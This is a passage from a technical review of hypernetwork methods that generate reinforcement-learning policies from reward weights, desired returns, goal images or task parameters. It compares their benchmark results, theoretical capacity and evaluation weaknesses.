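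The proof shows that a lower bound on PSL-MORL's capacity exceeds an upper bound on PD-MORL's. But the lower bound grows with the limits on the size of the hypernetwork's parameters, and the proof sets those limits high enough for the inequality to hold. Raising the limits on PD-MORL's parameters would also raise its upper bound. The theorem therefore shows that a hypernetwork with large enough parameters has more capacity than a conditioned policy whose parameter limits are fixed, which is a weak basis for preferring one design. Extra capacity also does not guarantee that the policy for a given ω maximises ω·J.

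A second theorem, taken from earlier work, states that repeated updates to the value function converge to the optimal values for every ω. It assumes that each update can change the value function freely at every point. This assumption does not hold for a hypernetwork trained on samples, because an update for one ω also changes the values for nearby ω.

### Hyper-MORL: every policy in one slice of weight space

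Shu and colleagues generate the whole policy, with no shared θ₁ to mix in and a much more restricted hypernetwork. Hyper-MORL computes

H(ω) = W f(ω) + b

where f is a small network that turns ω into ten numbers. For the walker, H outputs 11,150 numbers, which cover the policy and the network that estimates its values. The vector b is one complete set of these numbers. The matrix W holds ten directions in which H can move away from b, and f(ω) sets how far to go in each.

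Hyper-MORL can therefore generate only policies that lie in a ten-dimensional slice of the 11,150-dimensional parameter space. After training, a new ω can only produce another mixture of the same ten changes. Shu and colleagues chose this form because the Pareto set of a problem with m objectives is generally a surface with m − 1 dimensions (a curve when there are two objectives), however many parameters the policy has.

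The first 15% of the simulation steps are a warm-up. W is zero during this stage, so every ω gives the same policy, b, which the algorithm improves with equal weight on all objectives. In the main stage, each update draws six random sets of reward weights (15 if there are three objectives), runs the generated policy for each, and averages the resulting changes to H. The learning algorithm is PPO, which limits how much a policy can change in one update.

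Shu and colleagues compared Hyper-MORL with PD-MORL and with PG-MORL, which evolves a population of separate policies, on seven robot tasks with nine runs per method. Hyper-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on four tasks: the walker, the ant and two versions of the hopper. On the walker it scored 5.37 million, against 5.08 million for PD-MORL and 4.41 million for PG-MORL. It also had the fewest trained parameters on every task.

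In this comparison, PD-MORL trained for only 10 million steps on each task, while the other two methods trained for between 12 and 120 million. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of PD-MORL's poor results, but estimate that matching the other methods' step count on the humanoid would have taken it about 40 days.

They also varied the number of features in f from 1 to 20. On the ant, Hyper-MORL beat PG-MORL even with one feature. Shu and colleagues say the resulting policies lie on a curve, but with one feature the formula can only produce a straight line. The three-objective hopper needed at least three features for good results. The warm-up improved hypervolume by more than 40% on the swimmer and the humanoid, but changed it by less than 10% in either direction elsewhere.

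In a two-dimensional plot, the walker's policies formed a simple curve, whereas PG-MORL's policies formed separate groups in the two tasks where Shu and colleagues compared them. The curve is expected, since a continuous function of one free number traces a connected line. It is more informative that policies on such a line perform well, because the PG-MORL paper had concluded that no single continuous family could represent the Pareto set on these tasks.

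Hyper-MORL did worst on the cheetah, with a hypervolume of 5.53 million against 5.89 million for PD-MORL. It mapped many different reward weights to one end of the front, and two similar values of ω produced clearly different policies. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the weighted sum, which cannot pick out solutions on flat or inward-bending stretches of the front. If they are right, Hyper-MORL may be following the reward correctly, since the policy that maximises ω·J can change abruptly as ω changes. Its lower hypervolume would then result from doing what the reward specified. Štafa and colleagues found gaps in the same region of the cheetah's front with a conditioned policy, and they also suspect the weighted sum.

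### MORLAX: thousands of robots at once

MORLAX takes the same formula and adapts it to graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of robots in parallel. Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *MO-Playground*, released it with a set of robot tasks. Hyper-MORL used one hypernetwork for both the policy and its value estimates, so an update for one could interfere with the other. MORLAX trains two:

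θ = M_π f_π(ω) + b_π

φ = M_V f_V(ω) + b_V

The actor hypernetwork outputs the policy weights θ. The critic hypernetwork outputs the weights φ of a network that estimates the return on each objective separately. PPO combines these estimates with ω to evaluate whether an action did better than expected.

For every update, MORLAX draws K sets of reward weights and assigns each to an equal share of the simulated robots. Janwani and colleagues found that using a few sets, each shared by many robots, often worked better than using thousands, probably because averaging over many robots makes each update less noisy. MORLAX can also reserve some groups of robots for the extremes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), where only one objective counts. Janwani and colleagues recommend at least eight groups, with one reserved for each objective. With eight groups, a quarter of the robots would train at the extremes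 if there were two objectives, and three-quarters if there were six.

Janwani and colleagues compared MORLAX with Hyper-MORL and with AMOR, a conditioned policy that also runs on graphics processors. All three had similar numbers of trainable parameters. MORLAX reached the highest hypervolume on all five benchmark robots:

| Robot | MORLAX | AMOR | Hyper-MORL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah | 5.75 | 5.74 | 5.58 |
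| Walker | 6.48 | 3.07 | 5.28 |
| Ant | 30.5 | 29.2 | 27.0 |
| Hopper | 14.8 | 8.14 | 5.97 |
| Humanoid | 5.45 | 3.55 | 0.743 |

These figures, also in millions, are each method's best results and don't include the spread across repeated runs. They aren't comparable with the PSL-MORL figures because the tasks differ from the earlier versions. On the humanoid, Hyper-MORL had by far the lowest hypervolume but the best possible score for spacing, which measures how evenly solutions lie along the front.

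Janwani and colleagues report that MORLAX was 26 to 271 times as fast as Hyper-MORL and up to 19 times as fast as AMOR, although AMOR was faster on the cheetah. They measured the time each method took to reach the lowest of the three methods' final hypervolumes. On the humanoid, where the speed-up was 271-fold, that hypervolume was only 14% of MORLAX's final one. MORLAX took 31 minutes to reach its best result there, while Hyper-MORL took almost seven hours to reach a much worse one.

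Much of the speedup comes from the hardware. On the cheetah, MORLAX simulated 22.8 times as many steps per second as Hyper-MORL and reached the performance threshold 34.4 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for changes to the algorithm.

The most ambitious test used a simulation of BRUCE, a humanoid robot with 16 powered joints. The six objectives were following the commanded movement, following reference joint positions, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes. The robot walked faster and more efficiently under one generated policy that swung its arms than under one that held them rigid. The same behaviour can therefore score well on several rewards, which makes it harder to infer a policy's reward from its behaviour.

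### Which reward weights the tests covered

| Method | Reward weights in training | Reward weights in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSL-MORL | Uniform draws from all possible values | Not listed |
| Hyper-MORL | Equal weights in the warm-up, then random draws from all possible values | 200 evenly spread values for two objectives, 420 for three |
| MORLAX | Uniform draws from all possible values, with optional groups at the extremes | Not listed for the benchmarks; 30,720 policies plotted for BRUCE |

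None of the three experiments withheld a region of reward weights. With two objectives, ω has one free number, and after a thousand uniform draws the average gap between neighbouring values is about 0.001. H may not have trained on an exact test value, but it has trained on close values on both sides. These experiments therefore measure how well H learned its training tasks, and provide much weaker evidence about unseen rewards than HyperZero's held-out speeds did.

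Uniform draws become less thorough as objectives are added. The chance that a single objective receives more than 90% of the weight is

m × 0.1^(m−1)

for m objectives. This is 20% for two objectives and 3% for three, but only 0.006% for six. A six-objective hypernetwork trained on uniform draws alone could handle nearly all such requests badly and still have an excellent average return. MORLAX's reserved groups cover the exact extremes. A request to put 92% of the weight on saving energy and 8% on smoothness would still fall between an extreme that H has practised and random draws that mostly lie far away.

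## Generating policies from goal images and desired returns

An operator who wants a particular walk from MORLAX's humanoid has to find six reward weights that produce it. Specifying the result is often easier, either as a desired return or as an image of the goal, and hypernetworks can take either as input. However, neither defines a reward as exactly as ψ = 8 does, so it is harder to tell whether a policy did what the operator asked.

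### Asking for a score

*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces GoGePo, whose generator G receives a single number c, the exact return that the policy should earn. If c is 300, a policy that earns 340 misses the target by 40.

Ideally, training would minimise (J(θ) − c)², where J(θ) is the return that the generated weights θ really earn. But that return comes from running the policy in a simulator, and the training algorithm can't trace an error back through the simulator to θ. GoGePo therefore adds an evaluator V, a second network that predicts a policy's return. Training repeats four steps:

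1. Choose a command c, generate the weights G(c) and add a little random noise to them.
2. Run the policy for one episode and store its weights θ with the return r that it earned.
3. Train V to predict the stored returns, by minimising E[(r − V(θ))²].
4. Train G so that the predicted return of its output matches the command, by minimising E[(r − V(G(r)))²]. The stored returns now serve as commands.

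An earlier approach, upside-down reinforcement learning, trains one policy to repeat the actions that earned a given return. Very different behaviours can earn the same return, and a policy fitted to all of them may perform none of them well. GoGePo avoids this because G only has to produce one set of policy weights for which V predicts the return c.

The policies have two hidden layers of 256 units, with 65,536 weights between those layers alone. Shuffling the hidden units changes the list of weights but not the policy's behaviour, so V predicts the return from the policy's actions in 200 learned "probing states" rather than directly from its weights.

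During training, GoGePo sets the desired return 20 above the best so far. On the hopper, its final return averaged 2,589, against 2,340 for a random search over weights and 1,634 for DDPG, a standard learning algorithm. This target worked slightly better than the best return itself, which Faccio and colleagues take as a sign that the generator, G, generalises to new commands. They also warn that a much higher target would produce weights unlike any in the training data, where the generator can't be trusted.

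### Satisfying the evaluator

The weak point is step 4, where G trains only on predicted returns. Suppose V predicts a return of 300 for weights whose actual return is 50. If G outputs those weights for the command 300, its loss is zero, so step 4 won't change them. Training also pushes G toward weights for which V predicts the requested return, so G can output weights that V misjudges more often than it would by chance.

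Running the policy corrects the mistake, because step 2 stores the true return of 50 and step 3 then lowers the prediction. But only policies that are run get this correction. Late in training, GoGePo mostly runs policies for commands near the top of the range, and it draws recent policies from its memory more often than old ones, so predictions for middling commands are checked against new returns much less often. V can also be wrong because it gives the same prediction to any two policies that act alike in the 200 probing states, even if one of them falls over in other states.

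Faccio and colleagues tested GoGePo by commanding returns across the whole range and measuring each generated policy's return over ten episodes. On the hopper and a swimming robot, the returns followed the commands fairly well. On two other tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, the achieved returns looked more like a step, and commands for an intermediate return tended to produce policies near one extreme or the other. This doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that GoGePo can generate policies "with any desired return".

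The steps may appear even if the evaluator is accurate. Faccio and colleagues point out that some intermediate returns are hard or impossible to earn, for example when most of the reward comes from reaching a goal. Comparing V's prediction with the actual return would help identify the cause. If V predicted 500 for a policy that earned 1,000, the evaluator was wrong. If V also predicted 1,000, G failed to produce weights for which V predicts 500, perhaps because none exist.

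Even if a policy's return matched the command exactly, we would know little about how it behaves. The hopper's usual reward includes 1 point for every step that it stays upright, so a hopper could satisfy a command of 500 by standing still for 500 steps, or by hopping well for a while and then falling. Faccio and colleagues removed this bonus because methods that search over weights tend to converge on policies that stand still.

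### HyPoGen: imitating the steps of training

HyPoGen generates policies from task parameters such as speeds, but its design later became the basis for a generator that takes goal images. Its eight predicted updates stand in for ordinary training on expert recordings, which changes the weights in proportion to the policy's error and to the derivative of its output. Both depend on recordings, which a new task doesn't have. Ren and colleagues assume that the task parameter contains enough information to predict the changes without them. Each update comes from one block of the hypernetwork, which computes

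θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + λₖ(θₖ₋₁, ψ) · gₖ(θₖ₋₁, ψ)

where λₖ plays the role of the step size and error, and gₖ plays the role of the derivative. Inside gₖ, small networks estimate how each layer of the policy depends on its inputs and weights, and the block multiplies these estimates together in the order that the chain rule would. The blocks work on a compressed version of θ, and no part of the process measures a real error.

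Ren and colleagues checked whether the blocks behave like training steps by measuring the imitation loss after each one, on recordings that the hypernetwork did not receive as input. For the cheetah, the loss fell with every block, from 71.5 after the first to 1.6 after the eighth. The training objective only penalises the loss after the last block, so this steady fall is good evidence that the blocks do behave like training steps. The number of blocks matters less for performance, though. A version with one block averaged a return of 746, compared with 857 for eight blocks and 818 for twenty.

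HyPoGen did well when one unseen parameter varied and much worse when two did. The table gives its return as a share of the expert agents' return, after training on 20% of the parameter values:

| Unseen parameter | Cheetah | Finger | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 94% | 86% | 60% |
| Body length | 96% | 68% | 79% |
| Speed and length together | 67% | 40% | 50% |

When both varied, HyPoGen's lead over HyperZero also shrank to about 4% on all three robots.

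Ren and colleagues report separate results for parameters "outside the training distribution", which they define as more than one standard deviation from its centre. For the cheetah's 40 speeds, one standard deviation is about 6, so a speed of 7 would count as outside even if training had included 6.5 and 7.5. Many of these tests are therefore interpolation by this report's definition.

The robot-arm results also need to be compared with performance on the trained settings. With unseen settings for the stiffness of the arm's controller, HyPoGen lifted a cube in 97% of trials and HyperZero in none. But HyperZero also scored zero on the stiffness settings it had trained on, so it had never learned the task. The tests with cubes of different sizes are more informative. HyperZero's success rate at picking and placing cubes fell from 78% on trained sizes to 26% on unseen sizes, while HyPoGen's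 fell from 82% to 73%.

Of these tests, only the speed experiments could expose a policy with the wrong goal, because changing the stiffness or the cube size doesn't change the aim of the task. Ren and colleagues report rewards for the requested speed and show images of some runs, but they don't report the speeds the robots held. They note that HyperZero's cheetah couldn't keep its balance at a target of 5, which is a capability failure. At targets of −5 and −8, they count HyPoGen's "faster actual speed" as better performance. That is correct if the slower cheetah fell short of its target, but a policy that overshoots −5 may be following the reward for a different speed.

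Some of their averages would also not reveal such a policy, because they exclude failed episodes, defined as those where the reward stays below 0.05 for 50 frames in a row. A cheetah that ran smoothly in the wrong direction would presumably get almost no reward, so the filter would remove its episodes along with those where the cheetah fell over.

### Hyper-GoalNet: a picture of the result

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Hyper-GoalNet*, adapted HyPoGen's architecture for robot arms that receive a picture of the desired result. A pretrained image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, z. The hypernetwork takes two of these lists, z_g for the goal picture and z_t for the current camera image:

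θ = H(z_t, z_g)

The output θ contains all the weights of a three-layer policy. The policy chooses an action based on the last two camera images, which pass through the same encoder, and nine numbers describing the arm's state. It doesn't receive the goal image. Because z_t changes as the arm moves, H generates a new policy at every step. A variant called Hyper-GoalNet(G) uses only the goal image and generates one policy for the whole attempt.

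Training uses demonstrations and no rewards. The algorithm picks a moment in a demonstration, takes a random later frame as the goal, and penalises the squared difference between the generated policy's action and the demonstrated one.

Two further losses shape the encoder. The first trains a small network to predict the next z from the current z and the action, and adjusts the encoder to make this easier. The second penalises any step of a demonstration that takes the encoded image further from the goal:

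L_dist = E[Σ max(0, d(z_{t+1}, z_g) − d(z_t, z_g))]

Here d is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. A step that reduces the distance from 5 to 4.8 incurs no penalty, while one that increases it from 5 to 5.3 incurs a penalty of 0.3.

Zhou and colleagues trained on 950 demonstrations for each simulated task and tested on each version of a task with 50 attempts. The versions differ in how widely the objects' starting positions vary, and the table shows each task's success rate averaged over them. In the coffee task, the arm puts a capsule into a coffee machine and closes the lid. C-BeT and MimicPlay are conditioned policies that take the goal image as input.

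| Task | Hyper-GoalNet | C-BeT | MimicPlay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coffee | 77% | 55% | 24% |
| Putting a mug in a drawer | 62% | 40% | 16% |
| Three-piece assembly | 25% | 1% | 4% |
| Threading a needle | 46% | 32% | 7% |
| Nut assembly | 55% | 34% | 3% |
| Coffee preparation (longer) | 65% | 43% | 17% |
| Kitchen (longer) | 90% | 74% | 52% |

Some of this lead may come from failed training runs. C-BeT succeeded in 92% of attempts on the easiest coffee version, 0% on the middle one and 74% on the hardest. A method that could handle the hardest version could probably have learned the middle one too.

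The shaped encoder also accounts for a large part of the lead. Without the two shaping losses, Hyper-GoalNet's success on the coffee task fell from 77% to 31%, well below C-BeT's 55%. Adding the same losses to C-BeT raised its success to 69%.

Zhou and colleagues collected 70 to 100 human demonstrations on a real robot arm for each of four tasks: moving a cube to a target, stacking cubes, pulling open a drawer and sweeping. Hyper-GoalNet succeeded in 58 of 60 trials and C-BeT in 21.

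The simulated tests used new starting arrangements of the objects but no new tasks. The goal images could also be new, but they showed the same kind of finished state as the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues warn that goals unlike those in training can lead to erratic policies, which would be a capability failure.

### Does the arm follow the picture?

Every demonstration of the coffee task ends with a capsule in the machine and the lid closed, so a policy that made coffee whenever it saw a coffee machine would succeed without using the goal picture. Zhou and colleagues also tested BeT, a policy that receives no goal, but with an extra camera and a longer history of images. BeT succeeded in 66% of attempts on the easiest coffee version, 42% on the hardest and 26% on one of the mug tasks, compared with 94%, 62% and 46% for Hyper-GoalNet. The goal picture may explain Hyper-GoalNet's higher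 success rates, but so may the many other differences between the methods.

The training method does little to make Hyper-GoalNet rely on the goal image. At each moment in a demonstration, the target is the same recorded action, whichever later frame serves as the goal. The goal image can help only where similar situations in different demonstrations lead to different actions, which is less common when all the demonstrations end the same way. The shaping losses don't force the encoder to distinguish between goals either. Both losses would be zero if the encoder gave every image the same z, so only the imitation loss discourages this.

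Hyper-GoalNet's hypernetwork can also recognise the scene from the current camera image and choose weights for it. A variant without that image did about as well, averaging 50% against 52% on the shorter tasks and 80% against 78% on the longer ones. But that variant could still choose weights by recognising the scene, because the goal image also shows the coffee machine.

A better test would start from one arrangement of objects and use two goal images that require different actions, such as a cube on the left plate and the same cube on the right plate. An attempt would count as a success only if the result matched the goal image. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test. They used a fixed definition of success for each task, regardless of the goal image.

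Hyper-GoalNet's encoder would not be a reliable way to measure success in such a test. The method can detect when it has finished by checking whether the z of the current image is close enough to that of the goal image. On the hardest coffee version, it classified 37 of 50 attempts as successes, when only 31 had succeeded. Given the reported recall of 90%, it misclassified about 9 of the 19 failures as successes.

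Other work comes closer to the test Hyper-GoalNet needs. *Hyper-Universal Policy Approximation* (2022) generated navigation policies from a single image and tried them on new maps and goals. It counted the positions from which each policy reached its goal, which directly checks whether the policy does what was requested. *EA-WM* (2026) tested a model that generates video of a robot's movements. It kept the first frame of a hammering task but replaced the instruction and arm trajectory with those from a bottle task, and the generated movement changed accordingly. This test is easier than the one Hyper-GoalNet needs because the supplied trajectory already describes how the arm should move.

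*DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested policies generated from written instructions on a real robot, using nine tasks that shared the same visual scene. A policy that ignored the instruction and always did the same task would succeed about one time in nine. DISC succeeded in 86.4% of trials and the best conditioned policy in 78.5%, so both must have made substantial use of the instruction. The paper also gives an example of the failure such tests are meant to catch. Told to turn on a stove and put a frying pan on it, a large pretrained robot model called π0.5 put the pan on the stove without turning it on, which was a separate task in the same kitchen.

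## What generating weights adds over giving the parameter as an input

Generated policies have beaten conditioned policies in most comparisons so far, even though both received the same task description. Any advantage must therefore come from how each design uses the task parameter. A motor with one input and one output is enough to show the difference.

### Multiplying by the task parameter

Suppose a controller senses a number x between −1 and 1 and should set a motor to a = c·x. The task parameter c is +1 if the motor turns the normal way and −1 if it turns the other way. A hypernetwork can solve this by outputting c as the policy's only weight, which the policy then multiplies by x.

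A conditioned policy receives c and x side by side. Such networks usually consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough here:

a = ReLU(x + c) + ReLU(−x − c) − 1

This is the same as |x + c| − 1. It equals x when c = 1 and −x when c = −1, so the conditioned policy is perfect on both tasks.

The formula no longer works when c can take any value in between, such as 0.5 for a motor that should respond at half strength. At c = 0 the correct action is always 0, but the formula gives |x| − 1, which drives the motor at full power in reverse when x = 0. Adding units and training tasks would shrink such errors but not remove them. Along the line where c = x, the correct answer is the curve x², while a ReLU network's output along any line is made of straight segments. Ten equal segments between −1 and 1 can stay within 0.01 of the curve,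 so the error inside the trained range is easy to make small. Outside that range, the last segment continues in a straight line and gives 2.8 at c = x = 2, where the correct answer is 4.

*On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (Galanti and Wolf, 2020) describes the conditioned design as a hypernetwork that controls only the first layer's biases, the constants added at each unit. In this design, the task parameter can shift where a unit switches on, as c does in |x + c|, but it can't change any of the weights on x, whereas a full hypernetwork can change them all.

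The motor example favors the hypernetwork because the policy it generates already has the right form. The hypernetwork still has to learn how the weight should depend on c. If training covers only c = 1 and c = −1, a hypernetwork that outputs c and one that outputs only the sign of c both fit the training data perfectly. Given c = 0.5, the second would run the motor at full strength instead of half.

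### How small the policy can be

Galanti and Wolf prove a more general version of this advantage. They consider functions of n state numbers and k task numbers, and ask how many weights a network needs to approximate the hardest such function to within an error ε. For functions with bounded slopes, a network for one task alone needs about ε^(−n) weights. They call a design modular if the network that acts needs no more than this when it has to cover every task. Their theorems give these sizes:

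- generated policy: about ε^(−n) weights
- conditioned policy: at least about ε^(−(n+k)) weights

With one state number and one task number, halving the allowed error doubles the size of the generated policy and quadruples that of the conditioned policy. The figure for the conditioned policy assumes that it receives a fixed-length summary of the task. If the summary can grow as the allowed error shrinks, the conditioned policy's size becomes ε^(−min(n+k, 2n)), which is still larger than the generated policy's.

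With a fixed-length summary, the two sizes differ by a factor of about ε^(−k), where ε is the error and k is how many numbers describe the task. At an error of 0.1, the factor is about 10 for a desired speed, which is a single number, and 100,000 for six reward weights that sum to one, which have five free numbers. These figures ignore constant factors and describe the worst case. By the same formula, a generated policy with the cheetah's 17 inputs would need 10¹⁷ weights at the same error. HyperZero's policy has 6,150, presumably because running is much simpler than the hardest function of 17 variables.

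The theorem on generated policies also sets no limit on the size of the hypernetwork, so the whole system may be large even though the policy is small. Galanti and Wolf show a saving in total weights by assuming that the right policy weights can be computed by applying a linear layer to a limited number of features of the task. Hyper-MORL's formula has this form, with ten features. Under this assumption, the total is about ε^(−n) + ε^(−k) weights instead of ε^(−(n+k)). If n and k are both 2 and the error ε is 0.1, that is about 200 weights instead of 10,000.

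Their synthetic experiment used a larger version of the motor problem. The target function multiplied each of 1,000 inputs by a weight that depended on the task, then added the results. The acting network had only ten hidden units. With three layers, the hypernetwork was more accurate than the conditioned design, and it kept improving as it got deeper. Adding layers to the conditioned design's task encoder made no difference. The hypernetwork also did much better at estimating how far an image had been rotated, with an acting network about a tenth the size of the conditioned design's.

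*Hyper-Universal Policy Approximation* found a similar pattern in navigation, using a picture of a nine-room map as the task parameter. It compared the two designs at about the same total number of weights, with acting networks of 16 to 256 units per layer. The generated policies had their largest lead when the acting network was small, and the conditioned policies came close to them as it grew. The lead at small sizes is useful for a small robot that downloads its policy from a larger computer. But both designs took the goal's position as an ordinary input, so the experiment shows that generating weights helps with a new map but doesn't test whether it helps with a new goal.

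The theorems show that suitable weights exist. Galanti and Wolf caution that gradient descent may not find them, although they take their experiments and the practical success of hypernetworks as signs that it probably does. For ordinary networks, *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason for doubt, citing evidence that a part of a network that has learned one subtask tends not to be reused for similar ones. The theorems also concern how well a network can match a function over the whole range of tasks, not how a network trained at only 34 speeds will behave at the speeds in between.

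### Noise in the learning signal

Two designs that can represent the same policies may learn them at different speeds. Keynan, Sarafian and Kraus (2021) argue in *Recomposing the Reinforcement Learning Building Blocks with Hypernetworks* that placing different kinds of input side by side gives reinforcement learning a poor gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight.

They begin with the action-value function. Algorithms such as TD3 improve a policy by following the slope of Q(s, a) with respect to the action. If Q is a linear function of the state and action placed side by side,

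Q = w_s·s + w_a·a

then its slope is w_a in every state, and the policy gets the same advice whether the robot is upright or falling over. If a hypernetwork computes the weights from the state, then

Q = w(s)·a

and the slope is w(s), which can be different in every state. In a deeper ReLU network, the state can affect the slope too, but only by switching units on and off.

Keynan and colleagues tested this by estimating the true slope from simulated runs and comparing its direction with the slope of each trained value network. The match was poor for every design, but best for the hypernetwork that received the state. Only that design's slope pointed even slightly in the right direction, on average, throughout training. A hypernetwork that received the action instead generally did worse than an ordinary network, so it matters which input the weights are generated from.

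Keynan and colleagues make a similar argument about task parameters. When the task parameter generates the policy, the algorithm can sum the gradients from all the states within a task before passing them back through H. In a conditioned policy, every combination of state and task acts directly on the shared weights. They therefore expected the hypernetwork's updates to be less noisy. To check, they computed 50 independent updates at each of four points in training. The resulting hypernetwork policies varied much less in performance than the conditioned ones.

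Putting hypernetworks into four existing algorithms raised average final performance by 10% to 70%. Two of them, TD3 and SAC, learned a single task and used the state as the hypernetwork's input, so their gains don't show whether hypernetworks help with task parameters. The other two were MAML and PEARL. Given the true direction or speed as a task parameter, MAML with a hypernetwork scored roughly 50% higher than MAML with a conditioned policy. It also performed as well before adapting to a task as afterwards, which makes it much like zero-shot generators such as HyperZero.

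To test extrapolation in the PEARL experiments, Keynan and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah on target speeds from 0 to 2.5 and tested it on targets from 2.5 to 3. The hypernetwork version earned slightly less reward than the original PEARL on the training speeds but more on the new ones, so a better fit to the training tasks can't explain its advantage there.

It is less clear that generating the policy explains this result. The hypernetwork version also changed the value function, whose weights were generated from the state, with the task as an ordinary input. Keynan and colleagues chose this design because they found that it generalised better. (HyperZero and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* instead generate the value function from the task.) PEARL also infers the task from recorded steps that include rewards, so it has information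 about a new target that HyperZero would lack. The test range is also narrow. If the targets are spread evenly, a cheetah that ignores them and holds a speed of 2.5 loses an average of only 0.25 per step.

### Starting weights and simple baselines

Generating weights also makes training more fragile. Researchers normally choose the size of a network's random starting weights so that signals neither explode nor vanish as they pass through the layers. A generated policy's starting weights are the outputs of another random network, so the usual rules don't give them the right size.

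*Hypernetworks in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2022) proposed a simple remedy called Bias-HyperInit, which sets the weights of the hypernetwork's last layer to zero and stores an ordinary set of starting weights in its biases. Every task then begins with the same policy, and the policies become different during training. Hyper-MORL's warm-up stage, which holds the matrix W at zero, has a similar effect.

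They tested it in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. A task encoder reads the agent's recent experience, including rewards, and its summary goes either to the policy as an input or to a hypernetwork. Kaiming and orthogonal are two standard starting rules for ordinary networks. The average returns were:

| Design | Cheetah, direction | Walker | Ant, direction | Humanoid |
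| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioned policy | 2,104 | 1,828 | 1,167 | 1,842 |
| Hypernetwork, Kaiming | 378 | 331 | 253 | 266 |
| Hypernetwork, orthogonal | 1,379 | 1,687 | 1,127 | 1,126 |
| Hypernetwork, Bias-HyperInit | 2,300 | 1,994 | 1,328 | 1,678 |

The hypernetwork's return was at most about a fifth of the conditioned policy's when it was initialized with the Kaiming rule. With Bias-HyperInit, it did better than the conditioned policy on three of the four robots, but the difference was statistically significant only for the ant. The conditioned policy was already close to optimal on these tasks, so there was little room for improvement.

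Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, left more room for improvement. In its ML10 benchmark, an agent trains on ten tasks, such as opening a window, and is then tested on five others. The conditioned policy succeeded in 33.8% of attempts on the training tasks and 10.2% on the new ones, while the hypernetwork with Bias-HyperInit succeeded in 32.0% and 23.9%. Because the two designs did about equally well in training, this is better evidence than most that generating weights can help with new tasks, though it comes from only three runs of each design. On a second benchmark, which tests picking up and placing an object, the hypernetwork succeeded in 42.9% of attempts and the conditioned policy in 4.4%. The true gap may be much smaller, because the conditioned policy's original developers had reported 29%, which Beck and colleagues could not reproduce.

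*Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, a follow-up with three of the same researchers, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A recurrent network reads the agent's history step by step and condenses it into a summary. In the plain version, the policy receives only this summary. In the hypernetwork version, the summary generates the policy's weights, and the policy receives the current state directly. The hypernetwork version did much better, but the improvement could have come from the generated weights, the direct access to the state, or both. The researchers therefore built a third version without a hypernetwork, in which the policy receives both the summary and the current state.

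That small change accounted for much of the improvement. The third version did about as well as the hypernetwork when the ant had to run in a target direction and when the cheetah had to run at a target speed. The hypernetwork therefore added little on target speeds, the closest match to HyperZero's problem. It remained better on the other tasks, including one where the cheetah had to run either forwards or backwards. This fits the motor example, where the sign of every response has to flip. But the agent trains on both directions, the only two tasks in that family, so the result doesn't measure transfer to an unseen task.

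The follow-up also measured how sensitive the outputs were to the task summary. In tests on the walker, the two worst designs were the most sensitive, and the researchers suggest that low sensitivity keeps training stable. But if a generator's output doesn't depend on the reward parameters ψ at the start, as Bias-HyperInit requires, it may still depend on them too weakly if training stops early.

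### Generalising over policies or over actions

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues offer a broader explanation for HyperZero's success, which they present as a hypothesis and did not test separately. They argue that a conditioned policy can generalise only over actions, because it learns to map states and task parameters to actions, (s, ψ, μ) → a, while a hypernetwork generalises over policies, because it learns to map task parameters to policies, (ψ, μ) → π.

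Giving ψ as an input lets it alter the policy only through the first-layer biases, whereas generating the weights lets ψ alter every weight. Both designs map task parameters to policies, since fixing ψ at 8 in a conditioned policy gives one policy, π(s, 8), and changing ψ gives another. Both also learn from the same recorded actions. HyperZero's loss never compares the generated weights with an expert's weights, so H has no examples of correct policies in weight space to generalise from.

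This difference could still affect how the two designs fail. In the motor example, the hypernetwork can only generate rules of the form a = w·x, so even if it gets w wrong, the policy is right for some other value of c. At c = 0, the conditioned policy's rule is a = |x| − 1, which is not right for any c. So when the generated policy is simple enough, generalising over policies makes the errors coherent. Coherent errors may score better than incoherent ones, but they are also closer to goal misgeneralisation.

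A policy with thousands of weights loses this guarantee. Take the rule a = x, written with two ReLU units as

a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The weights into the two units are (1, −1) and the weights out of them are also (1, −1). Swapping the units changes both lists to (−1, 1) and leaves the behaviour unchanged. But halfway between these two sets of weights, every weight is zero and the motor never moves. If H learned one arrangement for speed 2 and the other for speed 3, a smooth path between them could pass through a policy that can't run. Starting every task from the same weights makes this less likely, but training doesn't prevent it, because the training loss measures policies only at trained values of ψ.

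Results on unseen tasks are also mixed. Ren and colleagues found that HyperZero usually did worse than a plain conditioned policy on robot arms with new physical properties. But *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) found an advantage for generated weights when the task parameters included irrelevant numbers that changed between training and testing. The conditioned policies failed to generalise, while a policy with the Decision Adapter, a small module whose weights are generated, performed well. Both studies varied the physics and not the reward.

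### Extra capacity and unseen tasks

Many of the comparisons also give the hypernetwork more weights. HyperZero had about four times as many as the conditioned policy it was compared with. Keynan and colleagues tested ordinary networks with as many weights as their hypernetwork only in the single-task experiments, where the hypernetwork beat them in nearly every case. Beck and colleagues compared designs of different sizes on the cheetah and the walker, and found that for the same total number of weights, the hypernetwork did better only when that total was large enough. In a small system, the conditioned policy may make better use of the available weights.

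Even a fair comparison of size would not show how the extra flexibility affects performance on a new task. Beck and colleagues describe a special case in which the hypernetwork is a single linear layer without biases, and its input is a list with a 1 in the position of the current task and zeros everywhere else. Each task then selects its own column of weights, which is equivalent to training a separate policy for every task. This hypernetwork can fit any number of training tasks without interference between them. But if someone adds a new task, its column still holds its starting values, because training on the other tasks never changed it.

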